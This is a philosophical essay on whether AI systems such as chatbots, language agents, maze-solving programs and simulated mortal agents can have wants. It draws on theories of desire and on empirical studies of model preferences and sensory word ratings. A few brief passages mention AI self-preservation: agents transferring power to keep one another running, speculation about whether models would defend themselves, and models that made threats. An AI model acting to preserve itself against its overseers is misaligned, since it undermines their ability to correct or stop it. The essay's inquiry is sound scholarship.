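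A single run of a language model computes a function, as a calculator does. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) stresses that models that reason step by step are still token-completion models, because their developers implement the reasoning through token completion. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that a system that is very good at predicting the next token necessarily has some sort of understanding. One of its examples is a passage from an algebraic geometry textbook in which a missing word is hard to predict.

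Block's machine is a counterexample to "necessarily", since a big enough table could supply the missing words too. But a language model can't be that table, because even one with trillions of adjustable values has far too little room for $10^{1500}$ conversations. It has to produce most of its replies in some other way, and we can't infer what that way is from the fact that it completes tokens.

It also doesn't tell us what a program that contains the model can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that when developers put a model in a loop with tools, predicting tokens can amount to choosing actions. It recommends describing the whole system people use, including the tools and the method of choosing tokens, not just what developers trained the model to predict.

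Suppose an office gives such a system access to its stock list and tells it to keep 20 boxes of printer paper in the cupboard. Every morning the system reads the list. If it finds 13 boxes, it orders 7. If somebody then takes 4 for a mailing, the system orders 4 the next day, though nobody has told it about the mailing. The system passes the same test as the heater, because the number of boxes returns to 20 whatever changes it. Each run of the model is still a function, just as each step of the heater is.

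The target is in the office's instructions. If the manager changes "20" to "5", the system will stop ordering until there are fewer than 5 boxes left, and it loses nothing either way. The system is in a closed loop with the world, but that is no more reason to think the system wants paper than the heater's loop is to think the heater wants warmth. Training might give a model targets that no instruction mentions, and engineers can build machines that monitor their own batteries. In those cases it is harder to say that the target belongs to the user.

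### People as transformations

A nervous system also turns inputs into outputs. Light, sound and pressure affect the sense organs, and muscles contract. Block argues that we could in principle list everything a person would do. Suppose that a device over each of her sense organs rounded off every signal, as a digital camera does, but so finely that it made no difference to her thoughts or behaviour. There would then be only a finite number of sequences of inputs that she could receive in an hour. For a person in a given starting state, we could write

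$$y_t = F(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t),$$

where the $x$'s are the inputs she has received so far and $y_t$ is what she does next, and put the values of $F$ in an enormous table.

Block uses this to argue that a robot with such a table could behave as she does in every situation and still not be intelligent. This doesn't show that she lacks intelligence, because she doesn't consult the table as the robot does. It only describes her behaviour. Nor does it show that she lacks wants. When she asks for water, the table lists the request as the output for that sequence of inputs, but she may also be thirsty.

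### Dismissing a mind by naming its mechanism

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments that language models lack mental states because of how the models work or how developers trained them. (Two of the four authors work at Google.) Some people argue that mental states are superfluous because matrix multiplication or next-token prediction already explains what the model does. Others argue that a model can't have a certain mental state because it lacks something the state requires, such as a body.

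An argument of the first kind works only if the two explanations compete and the one without mental states is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they usually compete. Most people think that a woman reached for a glass because she wanted water and also because certain neurons fired. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out wants in a model has to explain why firing neurons don't rule them out in the woman. Training a model to predict text doesn't obviously rule out mental abilities either. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so the model may have learned some arithmetic.

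They also think these explanations often explain too little. "It predicts the next token" applies equally well whether the model answers a question correctly or not. The hypothesis that a model can keep track of what other people believe at least predicts which puzzles it will solve. Details of the mechanism can also count in a model's favor. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake may be more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

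This reply works against "it's just multiplying matrices", but not against every claim that a system is "just" doing something. If a chatbot turned out to be one of Block's machines, "it's just looking up its answers" would be an excellent reason to deny that it wanted anything, because a lookup table can't contain a want and a belief that affect each other. Matrix multiplication can implement almost any arrangement of states, including a lookup table, so that description alone doesn't rule out wants. The sceptic needs to show that the mechanism excludes whatever a want requires.

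Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's training sometimes explains its output better than a mental state would. When a model reports having experiences, the many such reports in its training text plausibly explain why, so we don't need to suppose that it has experiences. Similarly, people have written a great deal about unpaid wages, so the chatbot's sentence "I demand to be paid" is by itself very weak evidence that it wants anything.

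They answer arguments of the second kind by saying that the required conditions are usually controversial. They agree that language models have no bodies, but cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness requires one. Someone who says that a model wants nothing because it has no body therefore needs an independent argument that wants require bodies, which premises 2 and 3 of the argument from the body are supposed to supply.

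They are more cautious than Cappelen and Dever. On a fairly undemanding account, a desire is an internal state with the right content and the right causes and effects. They argue that if a model has such a state, we may say that it desires something, provided we make clear which sense we mean. They admit that this account may not fully capture human desire, and they are much more reluctant to ascribe consciousness. They don't establish whether any model actually has such a state, which depends on what is inside it.

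### What "only" could mean

According to premise 4, a system that only turns inputs into outputs has no body that must keep itself going. If "only" means just that we can describe the system as turning inputs into outputs, the premise is false, because we can describe people that way and they have such bodies.

A critic could instead reserve the word for systems whose outputs never affect their later inputs. A calculator would then qualify most of the time, and so would a thermostat on a workbench. A chatbot wouldn't, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and neither would the system that orders paper. Block's machine wouldn't qualify either, because its replies affect what the judge types next.

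The critic might mean that a chatbot turns inputs into outputs and has no living body that must keep itself going. Both claims are true, but the first adds nothing to her argument. The word "only" therefore describes a system rather than naming a kind of system, and whether a chatbot can want anything depends on whether wants require such a body.

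## Whether something that is not alive can want anything

An essay published by O'Reilly describes connecting AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to a smart speaker so that it could ask passers-by for a game. With a camera, it could greet likely opponents by name. The writer can imagine all this but not the computer wanting to play, and attributes this to having seen the inside of such machines. That can't be the whole explanation, because a surgeon who has seen the inside of a patient's head doesn't doubt that the patient wants to get better. The writer wonders whether the difficulty lies in machines or in a failure of imagination, which we can't settle without knowing what wanting is.

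### Four accounts of wanting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) introduces theories of desire with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will probably make some, she finds the thought of it pleasant, her mind keeps returning to it, and having tea seems like a good idea to her. The theories differ on which of these effects make her state a want and which just tend to come with it.

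The most widely held theory says that to want tea is to be disposed to act in ways that get you tea. Taken literally, this implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter. Many defenders therefore say that someone who wants tea is disposed to do whatever she *believes* will get her some. This revision also gives a reason to deny that a thermostat wants to warm the room. It is disposed to warm the room, but it has no beliefs about other ways to do so if the heater breaks.

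The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that one is off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) mention him in *AI Wellbeing* when they discuss Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. The man may have many true beliefs about how radios work, but most people would hesitate to say that he wants them on in the sense that Nora wants tea.

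On Timothy Schroeder's theory, which develops a suggestion of Dretske's, to want tea is to use representations of tea to drive a certain kind of learning. If Nora wants tea and comes across a tea shop on a new way home, for example, she becomes more likely to go that way again. Acting and feeling are only the usual effects of wanting on this theory, so a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as hard to accept.

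According to pleasure theories, to want tea is to be disposed to feel pleasure when you seem to have some and displeasure when you don't. Galen Strawson supported this view by imagining beings who can't act but are pleased or displeased by what happens. These beings seem to want whatever would please them. Critics answer that pleasure is normally an effect of getting what you want, so it can't be the want itself.

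According to good-based theories, to want tea is for it to appear good to you. Rats are a puzzle for these theories because rats seem to want to escape cats but probably don't represent anything as good.

The theories disagree about machines such as a thermostat, a chatbot, and a program that learned to escape a maze because its training code gave it a point whenever it reached the exit.

| What a want does | Thermostat | Maze program | Chatbot |
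|---|---|---|---|
| Disposes its holder to act | Has a want on the simple version, but not if wanting takes beliefs | Plausibly wants to get out | Depends on whether it keeps pursuing the same thing |
| Drives reward-based learning | Wants nothing, because it doesn't learn | May want to get out while training lasts | Wants nothing once training has stopped |
| Disposes its holder to feel pleasure | Wants nothing | Wants nothing unless it feels | Wants nothing unless it feels |
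| Makes something seem good | Wants nothing | Probably wants nothing | Calls things good, though they may not seem good to it |

During training, a procedure counts the maze program's points and adjusts the program in response. On Schroeder's theory, the program then wants to get out if the procedure is part of it and the program represents the exit. After training, points no longer change anything, so the theory has the odd consequence that the finished program wants nothing, even though it still heads for the exit wherever you put it. On the action theory, that behavior is good evidence of a want.

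Most chatbots have finished training by the time people talk to them. Stone and Stojnić point out that the scores used in that training track the combined preferences of paid raters, not the attitudes of the current user. So even if training gave a chatbot a want, it needn't be a want to please that user.

### Wanting without pleasure

If the pleasure theory is right, a chatbot that feels nothing wants nothing, however it behaves. Chalmers describes a case that counts against the theory. He imagines a more extreme version of the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who keep their emotions under control. His Vulcans are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering, and they may still have serious aims, such as advancing science.

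Suppose someone spends ten years trying to prove a theorem. When one method fails she tries another, and she turns down an easier job because it would leave her too little time. She feels no excitement when she finally succeeds. It would still be strange to say that she never wanted to prove it. Philosophers often use "desire" in a way that fits her. Frankish (2024), for example, uses it in *What are large language models doing?* to mean wanting something, with no suggestion of strong emotion.

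Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point with an imaginary agent who acts purely out of duty and gets no pleasure from doing so. They also mention Fred Feldman's character Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet and gets it, but feels no sensory pleasure. Feldman says that Stoicus still enjoys the quiet, so he is not a Vulcan, who would not be pleased about anything.

The Vulcan is a good reason to think that wanting requires neither pleasure nor pain. But she is conscious and alive, so she doesn't show that a system that is neither could want anything. Someone who has wanted new skates for months still wants them while he is asleep, which might seem to show that something can want without being conscious. But a pleasure theorist can say that the sleeper is disposed to be pleased if he wakes up and finds a pair by the bed. A system that is never conscious has no such disposition.

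### A party in Smallville

Most theories of desire don't mention being alive, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on many of them, some existing systems have wants. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled with *language agents* in 2023. Each agent is a language model with a file of memories and software that connects the two. The software records what the agent observes, uses the model to identify which memories matter, and prompts it each day for a plan, which the agent can revise as things happen.

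One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into the arrangements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it would be very hard to explain these conversations without mentioning the party, so the agent satisfies the action theory and interpretationism. They also think it satisfies Jerry Fodor's stricter theory, on which a want is an inner representation with the right causes and effects. The agent's goal is a meaningful sentence in a file, and that sentence affects what the agent does.

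The part about Fodor is too quick. The sentence in the file means what it does because English speakers use its words that way, just as "milk" does on a shopping list. If a want needs a representation with a meaning of its own, we have to look at the states inside the model that reads the file. Teleosemanticists and their critics disagree about whether those states have original intentionality.

Another reason for doubt is that someone could easily change the agent's goal. If Park's team had written that the agent wanted to prevent a party, it would presumably have gone round town trying to do that instead. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post on LessWrong, claims that AI's weakness at long tasks and its lack of want-like behaviour are more or less the same fact. One objection is that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected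 amount of X?" without wanting X. You could test this by asking it the same question about Y and seeing whether it still pursues X.

Coding agents make this objection more pressing because they can now do long tasks. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein describe how such an agent breaks an objective into smaller ones, writes and tests code across many files, and tries something else when a plan fails. They think it is natural to say that the agent wants to meet the user's specification. But the user supplied that goal, and they add that an agent's training, its operator's instructions and the user's instructions all shape its behaviour at once, with no clear order among them. They also say that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Some agents, however, now keep notes that they read at the start of later sessions.

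Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answer to the radio man might help here. They suggest that an agent is attracted to something when reasoning from its basic goals leads it there, which would rule out compulsions and mere habits. On this test, the Smallville agent is attracted to inviting its neighbours because it worked out that a party needs guests. But no reasoning led the agent to the goal of having a party, so the test doesn't explain why it is attracted to having one rather than just disposed to arrange one.

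### Whether a model's preferences hold still

Slight changes to a prompt can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have wants. If Nora asked for tea, then told a friend who worded the question differently that she disliked tea, we would doubt that she had any settled want for it.

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested how consistent models' choices were. They had each model choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500, and looked for cycles, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Two of the eight possible ways to make those three choices are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest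 models named the outcome they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

Those answers are much too consistent to be noise, but a model gives up nothing by giving them. A person who wants something will usually give up something else for it. In late 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had models play a game for points and told them that the option with the most points would also cause them pain. In other versions, a low-scoring option came with pleasure. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly went for points in at least one version until the stated pain or pleasure passed some threshold, and then mostly switched. The other models in the study didn't switch in this way.

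Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment, and varied the costs and rewards of their choices. The models' stated preferences generally matched their behavior, though more closely for some models than others. But their answers to a questionnaire about their wellbeing changed when the researchers reworded it without changing its meaning.

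Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. A later version, based on GPT-4, didn't change its offers, but as responder it tended to settle for less if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can adapt their plans to other players. It could equally be a sign that how much money a model tries to get depends on what it has just read, although the same may be true of people.

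In Keeling and Street's game, the pain existed only in the instructions. A model that avoided it may have been acting like a character who felt pain, as it had learned to do from a great deal of fiction. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) illustrate the general objection with a game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If you ask it to reveal the object and then rerun that step, it may name a different object that also fits all the answers. A person who had thought of an object would name the same one each time. Similarly, a chatbot that says it wants something may not have settled on a particular want. The objection applies equally to models that have demanded things or made threats.

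Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so the one playing chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem someone else requested yesterday. Or the model might have one steady aim behind all the roles it plays, such as pleasing the user, just as an actor playing a murderer wants applause. The first reply works better for an agent that spends days on a task than for a chatbot whose apparent want lasts three sentences. The second needs evidence that the model has an aim of its own, and what it says in a role can't provide that evidence because the words belong to the role.

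Researchers could look for such an aim inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein are hopeful about this because a model, unlike a brain, is completely open to inspection. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal patterns to beliefs and desires are too fragile on their own and need grounding in behaviour. They seem right about wants. A pattern that is active whenever a model writes about tea could be a want for tea, a belief about tea or just a record of the topic. We would have to see what the model does when it has a chance to get tea to tell which it is.

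### Building a need

Instead of looking for wants in systems that engineers built for other purposes, some researchers try to build agents with needs. In ordinary reward training, a programmer decides how many points food is worth, and it is worth the same to a full agent as to a starving one. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) proposed that the reward should depend on the agent's internal state. The agent has a variable $h$, such as its energy level, and a *set point* $h^*$ at which that variable ought to be. In a simple version, its *drive* is the distance between them,

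$$D(h) = |h^* - h|,$$

and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

$$r = D(h_{\text{before}}) - D(h_{\text{after}}).$$

Suppose the set point is 10 and a piece of food raises the level by 3. At level 6, the drive is 4. Eating brings the level to 9 and the drive down to 1, so the agent gets a reward of 3. At level 9, eating takes the level to 12, which is 2 too high. The drive rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is -1. The same food is good for the agent in one state and bad for it in another, and at level 8.5 eating it leaves the drive unchanged.

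The agent also can't increase its total reward by going hungry before a meal. If its level falls from 9 to 6, it receives a reward of -3, and eating enough to return to 9 gives it a reward of 3. Over any period, its total reward is its drive at the beginning minus its drive at the end.

This agent has something closer to hunger than the maze program has. But the programmer chose 10, and nothing happens at level 0 unless the programmer has added a rule that stops the agent. Even with such a rule, most experimenters just restart the agent. In the terms used here, it has a drive but may not need anything.

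In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots bodies that they could lose. The bodies would be made of soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a cut would damage the robot and the robot would detect it. The robot would also regulate its own condition, as an animal does. It could then judge events around it by their effect on its body, and Man and Damasio thought it might have something equivalent to feelings.

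Unlike a phone that is merely fragile, the robot would act to prevent damage. It would have the adaptivity that enactivists ask for, although people would still build its body and replace its parts. If it avoided a nail because nails had cut it before, it would count as wanting to stay in one piece under both the action and learning theories.

### An agent that can die

Giving a machine hunger or a soft skin does not give it anything to say. In August 2026 Sixin Chen and Taizhou Chen of Shantou University published *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, in which a simulated agent's survival depends on how it talks. They wanted to be able to switch on and off Birhane and McGann's conditions of embodiment, participation and precariousness.

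The agent starts with 350 points of health and can only lose them. At zero, it dies. Damage also gets worse as it weakens, to one and a half times the basic amount at half health. In each encounter, a partner asks it for something, either politely or in a businesslike way, and the surroundings then do about 4 points of damage unless the partner protects it. The agent has four options, with roughly these costs at full health:

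| What the agent does | Cost if protected | Cost if not |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses silently | (no chance of protection) | 4 |
| Refuses and appeals for protection | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Answers and appeals for protection | 1.75 | 5.75 |
| Answers and asks for protection in return | 1.75 | 5.75 |

An answer with probability $p$ of winning protection has an expected loss of $1.75 + 4(1-p)$. Silence has a loss of 4, so answering is better when $p$ is above about 44 per cent. The agent therefore has to learn which partners respond to which kind of appeal. It keeps a record of past encounters, gives more weight to requests phrased like the present one, and adjusts for what it knows about the partner.

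The agent then compares its options by how much life each is likely to leave it. Let $R(h)$ be the number of further encounters that it could expect at health $h$ if it stayed silent and nobody protected it. Its reward is the change in $R$:

$$r = R(h_{\text{after}}) - R(h_{\text{before}}).$$

Because health never rises, the reward is never positive. All the agent can do is lose life more slowly.

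Chen and Chen raised 100 agents among "aligned" partners, who tended to protect an agent if it added an appeal when answering a polite request, or asked for protection in return when answering a businesslike one. They raised another 100 among "mirrored" partners, who tended to protect agents for the opposite pairing, then repeated both conditions with 200 new agents. Each agent lived through up to 60 encounters. The agents leaned towards neither expression at first, but by the end they answered new requests with a lean of about 16 to 19 percentage points towards the expression that had tended to get them protected. Agents whose partners followed no such pattern developed no reliable lean. When Chen and Chen scrambled the record of which phrasing had gone with which outcome, most of the lean disappeared.

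The learning helped the agents survive slightly longer. They lived about one and a half encounters longer, out of roughly 27, than copies that ignored phrasing and partner, a gain of between 5 and 6 per cent. When they answered, they chose the suitable expression 69 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the copies. When a partner broke the usual pattern, agents that could learn about that individual lived more than three encounters longer than agents that couldn't.

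An agent's health affected what it said, but only slightly. Chen and Chen lowered a grown agent's health from enough for 50 more encounters to enough for one, without changing its memories. This shifted about five percentage points of probability between its options, compared with about 13 when they rephrased the partner's request.

To find out what mortality adds, the researchers continued the lives of grown agents under three conditions. Some agents stayed mortal, some got their health back after every encounter, and some had unchanging health and earned points for winning protection. In every condition, the agents still preferred the expressions that suited their upbringing, and the right expression raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points. Protection in one encounter left the agent healthier in the next only if the agent was mortal.

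That last result follows from the design, because restoring an agent's health prevents damage from carrying over. The more interesting result is that agents kept using what they had learned even when they had nothing lasting to lose. They had all grown up mortal, so the experiment doesn't test whether an immortal agent would learn the same lessons. But agents learn by counting how partners responded, without using their own health in the count, so there is no obvious reason an immortal agent would learn differently.

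The agent also learns much less language than the study's title may suggest. It never composes a sentence. Separate, fixed software turns each request into numbers and prints set words for each option, so the same agent could learn to press one of two buttons in response to a red or green light. Chen and Chen acknowledge other limits, including that they tested one configuration, with scripted partners and no human participants, and that the body has a single variable whose workings the agent doesn't have to learn.

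Chen and Chen's definition of linguistic participation is also loose. It covers a news recommender, because they count choosing articles as the system's linguistic act and the reader's clicks as the reply. They find that six earlier systems already meet all three of their conditions. One is a group of language model agents that lose power every turn and can transfer it to keep one another running. Chen and Chen don't claim that any of these systems is alive, and they describe self-production as a stronger condition than their own.

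On the action theory, the agent plausibly wants protection, since it tries whatever it expects will protect it. But its death is permanent partly because the experimenters chose not to reverse it. They saved each grown agent and ran copies of it through several different futures, so they could have brought back any that died.

### Neurons that work for their food

The agent's health is a number in a computer's memory. The computer gets power whether that number is 350 or 0, and regardless of what the agent says to its partners.

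For most of his career, Dennett defended the view that minds are a matter of what brains compute. His review of *Incomplete Nature*, by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, and a talk he gave in the same year show a change of mind. He compared a computer chip to a communist economy, because the power supply feeds every transistor regardless of how useful it has been. He thought a brain was more like a capitalist economy, because its neurons have to compete for energy, and he suggested that this competition might be essential to intelligence.

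Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, at first found this baffling, because if competition is what matters, software can simulate it. Genetic algorithms, which make programs compete and copy the winners, have done so for decades. He later came to think that simulation might be more demanding than it sounds. Suppose engineers replace a neuron with a tiny device that sends the same signals. To fit into the brain exactly as the neuron did, the device would also have to use energy the same way, rewire itself, and respond to any treatment a doctor gave the patient.

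*Desire homuncularism* argues that AlphaGo has a complex model of Go but a goal as "thin" as a thermostat's. It argues that the same may be true of language models, even those that control robots, and that they may lack caring that comes from the bottom up and is spread through the system. It calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", a phrase it takes from Frankish.

This fits the intuition that a Go program doesn't care whether it wins. But although a neuron that has to work for its food has a need, it isn't clear how billions of needs for energy add up to one person wanting a cup of tea. A whole doesn't necessarily have the needs of its parts, just as employees' need to eat doesn't make their company hungry.

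### The wrong temperature

Demski reports a thought experiment by a researcher called Sahil on what a simulated being's wants are about. You are lying in bed, adjusting the blankets, the window and the heater to stay comfortable. Without your noticing, an alien intelligence scans every molecule of you and your surroundings and runs a perfect simulation of them on a computer. If the computer overheats, it will stop, and so will the simulated you. But the simulated you knows nothing about the computer and goes on rearranging simulated blankets to regulate a simulated temperature.

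Sahil argues that the simulation cuts the connection between a person's thoughts and what her survival depends on. Your survival depends on the temperature you think about, but the simulated person thinks about temperature inside the simulation, while the heat that could end her existence builds up in the computer. He thinks software in general is insulated from its hardware in this way, and predicts that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very wilfully.

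One reader objected that the simulated person would die within the simulation if she got too cold there, so simulated temperature does for her what real temperature does for you. That seems right, so the thought experiment doesn't show that she wants nothing. She wants to be comfortable. She also needs the computer to stay cool but, like the sailors with scurvy, doesn't know what she needs. The experiment therefore separates her wants from her needs. It gives more reason to doubt that simulated hunger or health would make a program care about what really keeps it running.

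Demski replies that you could tell her about the computer. She could then ask for its temperature and try to get somebody to turn on a fan. Sahil accepts that a mind can be integrated with its hardware, but he expects this to be harder than Demski does. A person who gets too hot starts to sweat without knowing anything about physiology, while the simulated person would depend on somebody to tell her about overheating, and then about failing disks and unpaid electricity bills. But the sailors couldn't tell from their bodies what they lacked either, and they didn't need to know about vitamin C to want to live.

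## How much a system can learn from text alone

In a 2022 survey of researchers who study language software, 51 per cent of the 480 respondents said that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report this result in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* and illustrate the opposing view with the word "tickle". People know the sensation it names because they have bodies, whereas a language model has only processed the word alongside other words.

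How much a model can learn about tickling from those other words depends on how much of people's experience gets into writing. Researchers can measure this, but it is a narrower question than whether the model means anything.

### Rating words for taste and touch

Psychologists have collected large sets of ratings in which people say, for example, how much they experience honey by tasting it. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words for six senses and for actions with five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the feeling of what is happening inside your body, such as hunger. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated about 5,500 words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is.

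Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave four models nearly the same instructions and compared the answers on the 4,442 words that the two sets share. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all from 2023. When asked how much they experienced each word through the senses, the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience it. The study therefore measures how accurately models describe human experience. A model could rate "hungry", one of the practice words, perfectly without ever wanting food.

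The researchers measured agreement with a correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the words in the same order as people and 0 if the orders are unrelated. If a model ranks five words by taste and gets two neighbouring pairs the wrong way round, the correlation is 0.8. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for how pleasant things are, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives 0.58 for actions with the foot or leg.

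Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people, because people don't agree perfectly with one another either. On all seven qualities that don't refer to the body, they found no good evidence that GPT-4 agreed with a person less than another person would. The same was true of four of the six senses but only two of the five body parts. The other models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another on every sense and every body part. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were. This control matters because a model might have done fairly well just by giving high ratings to any word for a solid object.

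The researchers suggest two reasons why movement came out worst. People may seldom write about it, since few would mention turning their torso to put on a seat belt. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on actually moving. The results don't show which explanation is right, and only the second would support the idea that a speaker needs a body.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, but GPT-3.5 on text alone. GPT-4's agreement with people improved most on the qualities most closely connected with sight, and for sight itself it rose from 0.27 to 0.76. The strength of a quality's connection with sight explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the two models. It explained 26 per cent of the variation in improvement from PaLM 2 to Gemini, which was also trained on images. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI has never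 published. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that handles only text, did about as well as GPT-4, so training on images can't be the only way to reach that level of agreement.

### What newer models changed

Earlier work had also suggested that text carries information about the physical world. Besides the work on colour words and on Othello-GPT's board, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed in 2023 that they could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activity inside a Llama 2 model as it read the city's name.

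Newer models have closed much of the gap with people in sensory ratings of words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, including colour, taste or smell, emotion and time. Only self-motion concerned movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. The paper gives two estimates of how well two groups of people would agree, 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the best model is either close to the human level or almost at it.

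| Model | Accepts | Senses | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Text and images | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text and images | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Text | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Text and images | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3-VL 8B | Text and images | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Qwen 3 8B, which was trained without images, came much closer to people's ratings on the senses than its relative Qwen 3-VL 8B, which was trained with them. This shows that a model can match people's ratings fairly closely without images, though it doesn't show that images are useless, because the two models may differ in other ways. The scores in the self-motion column are harder to explain. They range from 0.19 to 0.69, with some of the most capable models near the bottom, and lack of a body can't account for the differences because none of the models has one.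 The larger models may be interpreting the question differently.

People and models differ much more when they list whatever comes to mind. Asked about "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis and colleagues had the models name four such things for each of 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into four groups: sensing and moving, feelings and other inner states, other people, and verbal associations. Every model gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did. For each word, the researchers also compared the models' mix of answers with people's. The highest correlation was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did no better.

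The models may leave out feelings for more ordinary reasons than not having any. The people in the original study were German speakers responding to German words, while the models responded to English translations. Translation can't fully explain the gap, because a second experiment, based on a study in English, also found a wide one. Chlapanis and his co-authors attribute the gap to training that rewards predicting a word from the words around it. Later training in how to give clear, impersonal answers may also push a model towards dictionary-like replies. The models do seem to contain information about feelings. When the researchers strengthened a pattern inside a small Gemma model that tracked people's ratings for inner states, the share of its answers that mentioned such states rose by about nine percentage points.

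Their figures cast doubt on their claim that the gap is specific to abstract words. The best model reached 0.53 on concrete words, which is better than on abstract words but still far below the level of agreement between people.

### Closing the gap with numbers

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's ratings by giving it more of the same kind of data. Although the model can process images, its ratings for sight initially had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. They trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on an evaluation set of 1,572.

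Their main measure compares whole patterns of ratings. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles than to roses once taste and touch are included. The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of words, once from people's ratings and once from the model's, then correlated the two sets of distances. The training raised this correlation from 0.19 to 0.72.

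A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but agreement about movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35. Memorising the ratings for particular words can't fully explain this. The model had probably learned a good deal about sensing and moving from its earlier training and was now learning to express it on the rating scale. Training it to answer questions about the senses helped much less, which also suggests that the format of the task matters.

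The model did not gain a new sensor or limb. A defender of sensory grounding can point out that the ratings came from people who can taste and move, so the model still depends on people's reports of their experience. This is true of the ratings and of all the other text the model was trained on.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if researchers can't measure any difference between a grounded and an ungrounded system's representations of the same concepts, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for whether language models are good models of the human mind. That is sensible for psychology, but the argument doesn't apply to whether the representations are about anything. The trained model and its accidental "Swamp" duplicate would give exactly the same ratings, but on the view that function comes from history, only the trained model would have states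 about honey.

### What people born blind know about colour

In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking his students what "red" means. They offer wavelengths of light or the codes computers use for colours, but children learn the word without knowing about either. He concludes that people learn what "red" means by experiencing red things.

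The philosopher John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow as an isolated fact but would never understand colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found nearly the reverse. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to know such facts, for instance that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs would probably be the same colour and that two cars might well not be. They also gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign has to be recognisable, whereas a car works equally well in any colour. According to The Psychologist, the blind participants could also make such inferences about objects they had never heard of when they knew only the object's category.

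Blind people seem to have worked out much of what they know about animals' appearance for themselves. Inverse describes an earlier study in which 20 blind and 20 sighted adults put animals in order of size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups disagreed most about colour, which sighted people find easiest to describe. If blind people had learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. The blind participants' answers suggested that they inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

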